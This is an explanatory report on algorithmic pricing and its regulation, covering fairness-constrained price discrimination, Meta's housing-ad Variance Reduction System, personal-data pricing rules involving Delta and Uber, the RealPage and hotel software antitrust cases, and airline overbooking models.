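The practical difficulty is that this rule depends on what people who bought nothing would have paid, and sales records don't contain that.

Cohen and colleagues also ran their model with three other demand curves. A little price fairness raised welfare in most of these simulations, and too much could again lead the seller to exclude a group. No-purchase valuation fairness no longer always raised welfare, and demand fairness could raise or lower welfare under one of the curves. These results all come from simulated customers, so they don't show how real customers would react to the rules.

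Forbidding the seller to use a protected trait may not equalize anything either. In one of their examples, the seller sets prices only by an unprotected feature, such as whether a customer is new or returning, and charges both protected groups the same within each category. About 42% of one group and 57% of the other buy. As long as customers in every category still buy, any price change moves both shares by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change.

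### Scarce seats and unknown demand

Cohen and colleagues leave limited stock and competing sellers for later research. Limited stock matters for airlines and hotels, and it can reverse some of these conclusions. Suppose the seller in the $2 example, with no supply cost, has only enough seats for a quarter of all customers. If it can charge the groups different prices, it charges group 1 $0.83 and group 2 $1.33, serving a sixth of group 1 and a third of group 2. If it must set one price, it charges $1.00 and sells every seat to group 2. Its profit falls 14%, but total welfare rises from $0.71 to $0.75 because the seats go to the people who value them most. A fairness rule can therefore raise total welfare while excluding the group it was meant to protect.

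When sellers compete, customers whom one seller prices out may buy from another, and a seller that has to raise its price to one group may lose that group altogether.

Real sellers also have to learn demand by trying prices. *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models*, by Xi Chen and co-authors, studies a seller that must obey Cohen and colleagues' price limit while it learns. The seller's regret is the profit it loses over T selling periods compared with a seller that knew demand from the start and obeyed the same limit. Regret grows roughly as √T in standard pricing problems without a fairness limit, but the best possible rate with the limit is about T^(4/5). Over a million periods, ignoring constants, regret would be about 1,000 without the limit and 63,000 with it.

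The reason is that α sets the permitted gap as a fraction of the gap between the two prices the seller would choose freely, so the seller has to find those prices before it knows what the rule allows. It can experiment without breaking the rule by charging both groups the same price, but the search is slow because profit is nearly flat around its peak. Two prices near the peak that differ by a small amount δ produce profits that differ by only about δ². Detecting such a difference takes on the order of 1/δ⁴ sales, mostly at prices the seller would rather not charge.

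After the search, the seller must still keep its gap about δ below its estimate to be sure of complying. Because the limit is binding, this margin reduces profit in proportion to δ in every period, or by about Tδ in total. The sum of 1/δ⁴ and Tδ is smallest when δ is around T^(−1/5), making the total loss of order T^(4/5). Halving the average loss per period therefore takes 32 times as many periods, compared with four times as many in the standard problem. The seller would not need this search if the limit were stated in dollars.

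### Meta's limit on housing ads

One fairness limit of this general kind ran on a very large system under a court-approved settlement with published targets. It applied to who saw advertisements, not to prices.

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for discrimination in housing ads. Advertisers choose an audience, and Meta's software decides who in it sees the ad. Meta has acknowledged that people's interests and activity can affect how ads reach different demographic groups, even when advertisers can't target by gender, age or zip code. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) for housing ads. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time.

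Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how the system works. Whenever Meta can show a user an ad, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user and ranks them by this formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta's software bids for them. The formula doesn't account for who has already seen the ad, so if the software predicts that women are more likely to click on an apartment listing, more women will see it.

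VRS compares two sets of shares. The eligible ratio is each group's share of all the ads that the chosen audience saw on Meta's services in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is its share of the times this ad appeared, which advertisers call impressions. The measure that the settlement calls variance is half the sum of the differences between them:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

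If the eligible audience is half men and half women but men receive 40% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%, so a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. Meta calculates variance for sex from users' profiles. For race, it uses four categories (Black, Hispanic, white and other) and estimates them from surnames and zip codes, with random noise added to protect privacy.

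While an ad runs, VRS keeps measuring the variance and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids by a multiplier to reduce it. A machine-learning model decides whether to raise or lower the bid for each viewer, using the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer that doesn't state race or gender. This resembles the self-adjusting penalties of Ramirez and colleagues, which rise while a system is over its limit and fall while it is under. VRS applies the fairness requirement through the bids and leaves the auction unchanged.

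### Targets and results

The settlement required only a set share of housing ads to have a variance at or below 10%, and a smaller share to have a variance at or below 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024.

| Housing ads | Variance limit | Required share of ads | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
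| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| At least 300 impressions | Race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| At least 300 impressions | Race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| Over 1,000 impressions | Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Over 1,000 impressions | Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Over 1,000 impressions | Race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Over 1,000 impressions | Race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat all eight targets by between 3.4 and 8 percentage points. It may have wanted a safety margin, but the margin also means delivery could have become somewhat more uneven without breaking the agreement. Meta had helped set the targets, which the settlement left the two sides to negotiate. If they had failed to agree, the settlement would have lapsed at the end of 2022.

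Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, with the Justice Department's consent. It recalculated the shares from totals that Meta supplied and got the same figures. It also ran Meta's method on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to the confidence threshold for assigning someone a race. It judged Meta's threshold of 50% reasonable.

Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data beyond what Meta reported, ran no test ads and received no information about costs. Guidehouse could confirm Meta's arithmetic but had little means of confirming the underlying counts.

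If Meta missed a target in one four-month period, it had to explain why and how it would fix the problem. After two misses in a row, either side could start a dispute process that could end in court. The Justice Department and Meta could agree to change the terms, and after at least 60 days of talks, either could ask the court to end the settlement. Guidehouse still applied the January 2023 targets in 2024, so the parties had not loosened them by then.

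### Room to comply without helping

The settlement counts impressions rather than people. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero variance, because each sex receives 100 impressions.

The target also counts every ad above the minimum size equally. The 81% target for race lets Meta leave 19% of ads above the limit. Imana and colleagues estimated from public data on 2024 political ads that if those were the largest 19%, they would account for about 79% of all impressions. They don't claim that Meta chose ads this way. Requiring a certain share of impressions to come from ads within the limit would prevent this.

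A company can also satisfy the rule by showing an ad to fewer people in the group that had been seeing more of it, without showing it to anyone new. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer from the advocacy group Upturn, lists several faults in the system, including that it allows this "leveling down" and that it ignores disability, national origin, and combinations of traits such as race and sex.

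Imana and colleagues tested VRS by running the same ads with and without it, each for 24 hours on a budget of $20. Running real housing ads without the housing label would have broken Meta's rules, so they used six other ads, including ads for a hair product, golf and college courses, and labelled one copy of each as housing. They repeated this for race and for gender on three audiences, making 36 pairs of ads.

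Without VRS, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 tests. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender variance was below 5% in 15 of 18 tests even without VRS, so VRS had less to correct. The researchers couldn't see the true eligible ratio, so they estimated it by averaging the results of the VRS ads, which partly assumes that those ads were close to it. Still, ads they expected to attract very different audiences were all within ten points of the same racial mix when VRS was on, and all outside that range when it was off.

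Ads with VRS also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six tests of the hair-product ad, fewer people in both compared groups saw it. These tests used small ads in North Carolina, so they are weak evidence about Meta's whole housing ad business, but Guidehouse couldn't have reported these effects because it never received the figures.

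Fairness didn't require this loss. Imana and colleagues also divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of comparisons, these campaigns reached more people in each group than VRS did for the same money. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, so the campaigns may not always have met the variance targets. Meta would also have to divide the budgets itself, since it doesn't let housing advertisers target by gender.

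Meta extended VRS to job and credit ads in the United States in October 2023 (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*), but the settlement's targets didn't apply to those ads. When Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under the housing label, 43% to 44% of its viewers were Black. Under the job and credit labels, 55% to 60% were, close to the 60% to 65% without VRS. This was one ad on three audiences, but it suggests that VRS changed who saw ads much less where Meta had no binding target.

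### After June 2026

When the two sides agreed on the targets in January 2023, the Justice Department said court oversight would last until June 27, 2026. That date has passed, and the settlement does not require Meta to run VRS afterwards.

It is unclear whether Meta still runs VRS. As of July 2026, Austin's post, which Meta used for updates on the system, had no entry later than December 2023. The settlement called for a Guidehouse report every four months until the settlement ended, but the Justice Department's web page on the case lists five, the last from October 2024 and revised that December. The department last updated the page in January 2025, so later reports may exist. In September 2026, ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' published terms, recorded a Meta help page that still covered rejected housing ads, but Meta could have kept its rules for advertisers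 and switched off VRS.

Meta has reasons both to end VRS and to keep it. Ending it might make housing ads cheaper and let them reach more people, and Meta would no longer have to report how the change affected who sees them. But the government's promise not to sue over the same allegations lasted only as long as the settlement. If delivery became skewed again, the Justice Department could bring a new case. It would first need evidence of the skew, which Meta no longer has to supply.

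## Rules on the data that pricing software may use

A rule on inputs restricts the data that pricing software may use. Unlike Meta's settlement, which set targets for who saw an ad and let Meta decide how to meet them, it sets no target for the resulting prices. The software still maximizes revenue, but it can't base a price difference between two customers on data it doesn't have. Regulators like such rules partly because the rules don't require them to estimate demand or decide how large a price gap is acceptable.

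Lawmakers and courts have dealt separately with the use of customers' personal data and the use of competitors' private data in pricing. Personal data helps a seller charge close to the most a customer would pay, while competitors' data helps it keep its price high without losing customers to a rival that undercuts it.

### Delta and Fetcherr

In the summer of 2025, Delta Air Lines told investors that it was using pricing tools from Fetcherr, an Israeli company, for about 3% of the flights it sold (Novak, 2026, *Delta Air Lines Sued Over Alleged AI Surveillance Pricing*). It planned to extend them to 20% of its domestic network by the end of that year (Shepardson, 2025, *Delta Air assures US lawmakers it will not personalize fares using AI*).

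Senators Ruben Gallego, Mark Warner and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Delta that July. They expected fares to rise to each customer's "pain point". They also objected that customers couldn't find out what data the two companies would collect or how they would train the algorithm. Axios (2025) summarized the letter in *Read: Senators raise alarm over Delta's AI pricing plan*.

Ten days later, Delta (2025) replied that it had never sold, tested or planned a fare that targets customers with individual prices based on personal data. It said Fetcherr's software forecasts demand from aggregated data and recommends price increases and decreases, which Delta's analysts then review and adjust. Delta also said it shares no personal information with Fetcherr. In a response published by his office, Gallego welcomed the use of aggregated data, if true, but asked why Delta's president had told investors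 about wanting to "get you the right offer in your hand at the right time". In November 2025, members of the House of Representatives complained in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Chuy García (2025) that Delta had failed to answer any of the senators' substantive questions.

Delta's two accounts may be compatible, because an airline can tailor an offer to a trip without knowing who is travelling. Delta's letter lists advance purchase, length of stay and refundability among the criteria that determine a fare. Airlines used such criteria to charge business travellers more long before they had access to browsing histories. A ban on using personal data would not stop this kind of price discrimination.

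Delta's letter also suggests a test of its claim. Anyone can look up fares on its website without signing in, so a tester could request the same itinerary at the same moment from a signed-in account and from an anonymous browser. A higher fare for the signed-in customer, repeated over many trials, would be hard to reconcile with Delta's denial. Equal fares would be weaker evidence for the denial, since software can also learn something from a device or its location. Delta also says it files its fares publicly several times a day through ATPCO, a clearing house for airline fares. Those filings show which fares exist but not which ones a particular shopper saw.

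In December 2026, eight plaintiffs sued Delta, Fetcherr and the travel technology company Sabre in Georgia, seeking class-action status. They allege that Delta feeds customer data to the two technology companies, whose systems use it to set fares, and that Delta obtains information from public records and credit agencies. Delta repeated its denial. It had told the senators that it shares no personal information with Fetcherr, and its records of what it sent could settle that part of the case.

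Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said in August 2026 that AI could raise the airline's profitability by 50% over several years, according to WBAP's *Delta's AI Bet Could Add Billions And Lift Profitability 50%* (2026). Bastian attributed the gain to lower costs and to better pricing and operations, so the figure doesn't show how much a limit on pricing data would cost Delta.

### Uber's fares and promotions

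Uber says it does not use personal data to set individual fares, but it may use such data to choose who gets a promotion, such as a discount for a rider who hasn't used the app in a while. It says neither fares nor promotions depend on phone model, battery level, or protected characteristics such as race, gender and disability. It shows riders the undiscounted fare and lets them opt out of personalized offers.

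A high fare with personal discounts can produce the same payments as personal fares, so the distinction matters less than it seems to. Suppose three riders would pay up to $12, $16 and $20 for the same trip, and each trip costs the company $8. If the company has to charge everyone the same, its best fare is $16. Two riders travel, the company makes a profit of $16, and one rider pays $4 less than the $20 they would have paid.

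Now suppose the company sets the fare at $20 and sends one rider a $4 discount and another an $8 discount. All three riders travel, each paying the most they were willing to pay, and the company makes $24. Every promotion lowers a price, as Uber promises, but one rider pays $4 more than under the single fare, and the riders' combined gain falls from $4 to zero.

The law firm Steptoe, in *Limits on surveillance pricing*, defends targeted coupons, arguing that they add purchases and so increase total economic surplus. The example supports this, since the $12 rider now travels and the total gain rises from $20 to $24, but the company receives all $24. If it had kept the ordinary fare at $16 and offered the $12 rider a $4 discount, it would have made $20 and nobody would have been worse off. The effect on riders therefore depends on whether the company raises its ordinary fare when it starts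 personalizing discounts, which Uber's principles don't address.

Private discounts are also harder for customers to compare. *Price fairness and strategic obfuscation* (Allender, Liaukonyte and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which buyers who could see others paying less had to be compensated with lower prices. Hiding the prices made buyers less concerned about what others paid and gave sellers more power to raise prices, although buyers then cared more about the seller's margin.

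Testers could check Uber's claim about fares by standing together and requesting the same trip from two accounts with different histories. Fares change from minute to minute, so one pair of requests would prove little. If the difference within a pair typically varies by $1.50 for unrelated reasons, testers would need about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 30 cents at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need established accounts, because new ones have no history for the software to use.

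An outsider could check the promotions only with figures from Uber, such as the share of trips taken at the full fare. If few riders pay the full fare, the discounts largely determine the price.

### When a neighbourhood stands in for race

Uber's fares can vary with the route and the time of day. Fares that depend on place can differ by race even if the software never receives a rider's race, because people of different races often live in different places.

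Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same number of riders. Black riders make up 80% of them in the first and 20% in the second, and a similar trip costs $12 from the first and $10 from the second. Black riders then pay $11.60 on average and other riders $10.40, even though everyone leaving from the same neighbourhood pays the same fare. Cohen and colleagues' example of a seller that ignores the protected trait works the same way.

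Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to report their trips, and the city publishes anonymized records. Pandey and Caliskan (2021) used about 100 million of them in *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*. They matched the areas where trips began and ended with census figures and compared fares per mile across neighbourhoods with different demographics. They combined the comparisons with a random-effects model, which allows the true difference to vary between comparisons.

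They measured each gap by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Fares per mile were higher in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents (a gap of 0.32), more poverty (0.28), younger residents (0.69) and more educated residents (0.24). If fares in both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, a random trip from the more expensive group costs more per mile than one from the cheaper group about 59% of the time when the gap is 0.32, and about 69% of the time when it is 0.69.

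These are differences between places, and the records don't give any rider's race. The city also rounds fares to the nearest $2.50 and leaves out the company's name. Trip length affects the comparison too, because a fare usually includes a fixed charge. If a company charges $4 plus $1 a mile everywhere, a two-mile trip costs $3 a mile and a ten-mile trip costs $1.40 a mile. A neighbourhood where people take short trips would look more expensive per mile even though the formula is the same.

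A shortage of nearby drivers could also raise fares, even if the software had learned nothing about who lives there. Fares were also higher where residents had more education, which doesn't fit a simple account in which disadvantaged riders pay more. The study is good evidence that fares per mile varied with the race and income of a neighbourhood's residents, but much weaker evidence about why.

Banning location data isn't practical, because the software needs the trip distance and the drivers' locations. A regulator could instead check whether prices still differ between neighbourhoods after accounting for trip length, time of day and the number of available drivers. Chicago's data allow part of that check, but only the companies know how many drivers were available at each moment.

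### Personalized pricing laws

New York State began by requiring disclosure under its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, passed in 2025. Many businesses must display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" when it is true. The law took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge rejected a free-speech challenge from the National Retail Federation. Ride-hailing companies don't have to count location as personal data if they use it only to calculate a fare from the trip's distance and duration.

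The New York Times reported that Uber started showing the notice to New York riders that month while maintaining that its fares reflect only geography and demand. A rider who sees the notice therefore can't tell whether the software used a purchase history or only the pickup point. An outsider can easily check whether a company displays the notice, but checking that a price shown without it involved no personal data requires the same kind of paired test as before, or access to the company's systems.

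In 2026 several states and cities went further, mostly starting with groceries. Maryland's law, in force since October 1, bars large food retailers and delivery services from using personal data to raise the price for a specific person. The law covers only tax-exempt food, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Connecticut's law took effect the same day, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026). One provision requires retailers to label prices that an automated system has raised using personal data, according to MultiState's *State Surveillance Pricing Laws Spread as Maryland Leads the Way*.

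New Jersey followed in July with a ban that covers personal data from websites and from in-store sensors and cameras, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reported that the state also froze new electronic shelf labels for a year.

In June, New York's legislature passed a broader bill, the One Fair Price Act, and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul. It would ban prices based on data that a company could trace to a person or device, including income, browsing history and real-time location (Godoy, 2026, *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*). Seattle enacted a ban in October. New York City's council approved one in November by 44 votes to 5, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum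 for bans grows nationwide*). Uber and other companies argued against the city's bill (Tissera, 2026, *Julie Menin's surveillance pricing ban passes the council*).

Maryland's law and both New York bills exempt discounts and loyalty programs. Student discounts are worth protecting, but a seller could also use the exemption to raise its ordinary price and personalize the discounts, as in the ride-hailing example. New York City's bill exempts only discounts that are "legitimate and transparent", a limit the city can enforce if it can find out how a company chose who received them.

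Customers can easily spot some violations. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, describes an investigation that the council cited, in which a television cost $499 on Target's app inside a store and $599 in its parking lot. Anyone with a phone could repeat that test because only the location changed, but a price that depends on months of a customer's purchases is much harder to reproduce.

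The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand information that outside testers lack. In October 2026 it ordered nine companies, including Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber and Lyft, to document within 45 days the inputs and tools they use to set prices. The orders are part of a market study and are not findings that anyone broke the law (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). The FTC also asked whether ride-hailing and delivery companies vary workers' pay based on their phone usage or their history of accepting offers. JetBlue responded that all its customers have access to the same fares (Durbin, 2026, *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data*).

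Federal action matters especially for airlines because the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 generally prevents states and cities from enforcing their own laws on air fares. Even a broad state ban might not apply to Delta. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), however, the Supreme Court allowed customers to sue an airline for breaking its own promises. The plaintiffs in the Delta case say that the airline violated its privacy policy, including a promise to offer the lowest applicable published fare. A voluntary promise about data may thus be easier to enforce against an airline than a state law.

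### How rivals' data can raise prices

Rules on competitors' data address a different harm. Software can raise prices for everyone in a market while treating all customers alike.

In a simple model of two similar hotels, a hotel that charges p dollars a night sells 120 − p + r/2 rooms, where r is the other hotel's price. Filling a room costs nothing extra. If each hotel chooses its own best price given the other's, each charges $80, sells 80 rooms and earns $6,400 a night. If one program sets both prices to maximize their combined revenue, each hotel charges $120, sells 60 rooms and earns $7,200.

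The difference arises because a competing hotel ignores the revenue its price cuts take from the other hotel. When it cuts its price by a dollar, it fills one more room, but half of that gain comes from the other hotel. A program that maximizes combined revenue includes that loss and so recommends fewer price cuts. Adding an omitted cost to the objective usually protects someone outside the firm, but here it protects a competitor at the guests' expense. Competition law is meant to keep that cost out of the objective.

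Shared data can have a similar effect even if the software maximizes each hotel's revenue separately, because quick and accurate information about rivals makes undercutting them less attractive. Suppose both hotels charge $120 and one cuts its price to $90. It earns $8,100 a night until the other responds, $900 more than before. Once both are back at $80, each earns $800 a night less than it did at $120. If the rival takes 90 nights to notice, the price cut brings in an extra $81,000 before then. If the rival notices the next day, the hotel gains only $900 and loses it within two nights.

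Software that uses only a hotel's own bookings doesn't have this effect in the same way, though it may still raise prices on busy nights by forecasting demand better. So a price increase after hotels adopt software doesn't show whether they are coordinating or forecasting better.

### The hotel rulings

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued Cendyn and several Las Vegas Strip hotels that licensed its pricing software. The trial judge dismissed the case in 2024, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in August 2025. By then the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with one another and were arguing instead that the hotels' separate licence agreements with Cendyn, taken together, restrained trade by raising room prices.

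The court ruled that competing hotels may buy the same pricing software from the same supplier. The agreements didn't require a hotel to accept the recommended price, and the case didn't involve software that passed one hotel's confidential data to another. The ruling doesn't approve pricing software in general, because it leaves open cases where a vendor pools private data or where hotels agree among themselves to use the vendor's prices.

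A federal judge in New Jersey had dismissed a similar case about Atlantic City casino hotels in September 2024, also finding that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. The plaintiffs had alleged that the hotels accepted about 90% of the software's recommendations. The Justice Department and the FTC had argued in that case that competitors can break the law by agreeing to start from the same software's prices, even if they often depart from them.

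The disagreement is about how much a hotel's right to reject recommendations matters. When a hotel is legally free to reject them but accepts nine in ten, the software largely sets its prices. But a high acceptance rate doesn't prove coordination, since a hotel would also accept good advice based only on its own bookings. To judge whether hotels are coordinating, an outsider would need to know which data went into the recommendations and how often hotels followed them. Delta's assurance that analysts oversee Fetcherr's recommendations is similarly incomplete, because its letter doesn't give an acceptance rate.

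### RealPage's settlement as a redesign

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave it current, private information about their leases and received recommendations based on one another's data. The government put RealPage's share of the market for such software at about 80%. In November 2025 the two sides filed a proposed settlement, subject to court approval, that would require a list of changes to the optimizer. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing and did not have to pay a fine.

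The most direct change is that RealPage's software may no longer use private data from a landlord's competitors when it recommends a rent. It may still use the landlord's own leases and public information. An inspector with access to the software could test compliance by altering a rival's private records, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Tenants couldn't run that test, because they see only the final rent.

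RealPage may still use private data from many landlords to train its models, which estimate how renters respond to prices, but the data must be at least 12 months old and may not come from active leases. Old records can show that apartments take longer to fill when rents rise by 5%, but not that the building across the street cut its rent last week. To check compliance, an inspector would compare the dates on the training records with the date of training, and check that RealPage hadn't added newer information under another name, for example as an adjustment factor.

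The models also may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. Without this limit, a model could learn from year-old data that landlords in one district tend to follow one another's increases, and use that pattern in its recommendations there. An inspector could enter the details of two identical buildings in different cities of the same state into the software, with identical public data, and check that the recommendations match. The limit also prevents models from accounting for ordinary local differences, such as those that may exist in how renters in a college town and a large city respond to prices.

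Other terms cover the software's recommendations and require RealPage to remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases or aligned the prices of competing users. Suppose the software may raise a rent by up to 5% a week but cut it by only 1%. If demand weakens and the best rent falls from $2,000 to $1,700, the software will take 17 weeks to reach $1,700. With a 5% limit in both directions, it would take four. The tighter limit on cuts would keep the rent above $1,700 for 13 more weeks, even if every forecast were correct.

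Outsiders can partly check this requirement. A tenants' group could record advertised rents each week and compare the size of the increases with the size of the cuts. A difference could have innocent causes, so the group would also want to compare the results with those from buildings that don't use the software. RealPage's logs would show more directly when a rule had blocked a cut the model recommended.

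The settlement also limits automatic acceptance, which turns a recommendation into the actual rent without anyone reviewing it. A landlord has to choose and configure that feature, so RealPage can't make it the default. An inspector could use configuration records to find out who switched it on. Because those records wouldn't reveal whether employees who approve rents by hand give them any thought, the inspector should also check how often employees change a recommendation and how long they take to decide.

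RealPage must also stop surveying landlords for sensitive information and discussing trends drawn from private data at its meetings about the software. These terms limit how people can share information that the software may no longer use. A court-appointed monitor checks compliance. If the monitor can examine the software and its records, this oversight is stronger than the oversight of Meta's housing ads, where Guidehouse had to rely on totals that Meta supplied.

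The settlement does not restrict the use of public data. Many landlords advertise their rents online, so software that scans the listings every day can still detect a price cut almost immediately. The settlement also sets no limit on rents, so high rents that persist without shared private data do not violate it. Experiments with AI agents have found that pricing programs can sometimes keep prices high without exchanging data. New York State went further in October 2025 with a law against rent-setting software that combines data from several landlords, whether or not the data are public. RealPage sued to block the law on free-speech grounds.

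### The customers who pay less

Pricing software also cuts prices. A hotel that expects empty rooms can discount them sooner, which benefits guests who would otherwise have stayed home. Delta makes a similar argument, stressing that Fetcherr recommends both higher and lower fares.

The best evidence on rents comes from *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2024), which compares buildings that adopted pricing software with others in the same markets. Adopters raised rents more in good times, but in downturns they lowered rents and filled more apartments. A tenant looking for a home during a recession could therefore be better off if the landlord uses the software.

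Calder-Wang and Kim also found that rents rose as more landlords in a market adopted the pricing software, including in buildings that didn't use it. An economic model in which users coordinated to some degree fitted their data better than one in which each landlord maximized only its own profit. They estimated that this coordination cost about $25 per apartment per month. In December 2024, White House economists estimated $70 a month for apartments priced with the software. Both figures depend on a model of what rents would have been under competition, so it is unsurprising that they differ.

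These findings support limiting shared data rather than banning pricing software. A landlord doesn't need a rival's private leases to see that its own apartments are empty and cut the rent. If restricting the data works as intended, tenants should keep most of those cuts while the coordinated increases shrink. Researchers could test this by comparing rents before and after RealPage changes its software, especially in areas where many landlords use it.

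Airlines are a harder case because the information that helps customers check fares can also help rivals coordinate them. Delta cites its public filings with ATPCO as evidence that everyone has access to the same fares. In 1992 the Justice Department sued ATPCO and several airlines, alleging that they used such filings to propose fare increases to one another before customers could buy at the new prices. The settlement largely barred them from announcing fares in advance.

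In November 2026 two ticket buyers filed a new suit against major airlines including Delta, United and American. They allege that the airlines kept fares high by sharing proprietary pricing information through a revamped ATPCO data hub, according to Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange*. Customers who want to check for personalized pricing need to see only the fares on sale, so a ban on sharing anything else would not stop them from checking.

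## Airline and hotel overbooking

Overbooking a flight means selling more tickets than the plane has seats. If more ticket holders turn up than the plane can seat, the airline has to deny boarding to some of them. A denied boarding is voluntary if the passenger accepts an offer to give up the seat, and involuntary otherwise.

In the 1960s many airlines let passengers miss a flight and use the full value of the ticket later, so fully booked flights often left with empty seats. Smith and colleagues estimated that 15% of the seats on American Airlines' sold-out flights would have gone unused without overbooking. According to *Overbooking with Substitutable Inventory Classes* (Karaesmen and van Ryzin, 2004), Smith and colleagues also estimated that overbooking brought American a benefit of more than $225 million in 1990. That is about half the average yearly benefit they credited to American's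 whole yield management system. No-shows have become less common as airlines have sold more restricted tickets. *Airline Consumer Protections* (2019), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, gives a typical rate of about 10% of final bookings.

### How many bookings to accept

The standard model in *Overbooking* (Gallego and Topaloglu, 2019) assumes that no-shows get a full refund. Suppose a flight has c seats and b bookings so far, and each passenger turns up with probability q. The fare is p, and each denied boarding costs the airline θ, which covers a seat on a later flight, compensation, meals and lost goodwill. Z(b) is the number of booked passengers who turn up.

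If the airline accepts one more booking and that passenger doesn't turn up, it refunds the fare and nothing changes. If the passenger does turn up, the airline keeps the fare, but it also has to refuse one more person if the flight is already full. The expected gain is therefore

q × [p − θ × P(Z(b) ≥ c)]

This is positive as long as P(Z(b) ≥ c) < p/θ, so the airline should accept another booking while the chance that passengers who show up will already fill the plane is below the fare divided by the cost of a denied boarding.

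A flight has 100 seats and a $200 fare, and each passenger has a 90% chance of turning up. If a denied boarding costs $500, the airline accepts another booking while there is less than a 40% chance (200/500) that at least 100 of the passengers already booked will turn up. That chance is 34.0% with 109 bookings and 45.4% with 110, so the airline stops at 110. If a denied boarding costs $2,000, the threshold is 10%. The chance is 8.5% with 106 bookings and 15.0% with 107, so the limit is 107.

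Overbooking substantially increases the airline's expected earnings at either denied-boarding cost. Without it, the airline would sell 100 tickets and earn $18,000 after refunds. With 110 bookings and a cost of $500 per denied boarding, it expects to earn $19,404 after refunds and denied-boarding costs.

When a denied boarding costs the airline less than the fare, the formula sets no limit on overbooking, because every extra passenger who turns up is profitable even if someone is left behind.

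The model also assumes that passengers decide independently of one another. A tour group that cancels together violates this assumption and makes the number of arrivals harder to predict. *Flight Overbooking*, an MIT lecture (Belobaba, 2006), gives the example of a 100-seat flight with an average no-show rate of 20%. An airline that planned for the average would accept 125 bookings. If the rate has a standard deviation of five percentage points and the airline wants to be 95% sure of seating everyone who shows up, it can accept only 113.

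### Limits on refusals

A booking limit that maximizes profit can lead to many denied boardings. Gallego and Topaloglu calculate that when a denied boarding costs twice the fare, roughly half of the flights that reach their booking limit will have to refuse someone. They say this is why many airlines set a target for the share of passengers refused. Many calculate one limit from costs and another from the target, then use the lower one.

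As early as 1975, Shlifer and Vardi's *An Airline Overbooking Policy* capped both the probability of a refusal and the expected number of refusals, alongside a calculation of profit. In *Models for Evaluating Airline Overbooking* (2002), Schubmehl, Turner and Boylan say that every major airline keeps overbooking below the profit-maximizing level because its staff could not handle the number of oversold flights that level would produce. Their student paper offers no data on this point, but a staffing limit would fit the policies that Gallego and Topaloglu describe.

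The table applies several rules to the 100-seat flight, assuming that enough people want tickets to reach each limit.

| Rule | Bookings accepted | Chance of refusing anyone | Refusals per 1,000 flights | Average empty seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overbooking | 100 | 0% | 0 | 10.0 |
| At most 1 refusal per 10,000 arrivals | 104 | 0.6% | 7 | 6.4 |
| At least a 95% chance of refusing nobody | 106 | 4.0% | 62 | 4.7 |
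| Denied boarding costs $2,000 | 107 | 8.1% | 138 | 3.8 |
| Denied boarding costs $500 | 110 | 32.9% | 792 | 1.8 |

The last two rows differ by only three bookings, but the number of refusals differs almost sixfold. An airline that underestimates the cost of a denied boarding will therefore do much more harm than the small change in its booking limit suggests. Belobaba says many airlines struggle to supply accurate figures for this cost, which includes lost goodwill. A limit on refusals avoids the problem because the airline only has to count the passengers it refuses.

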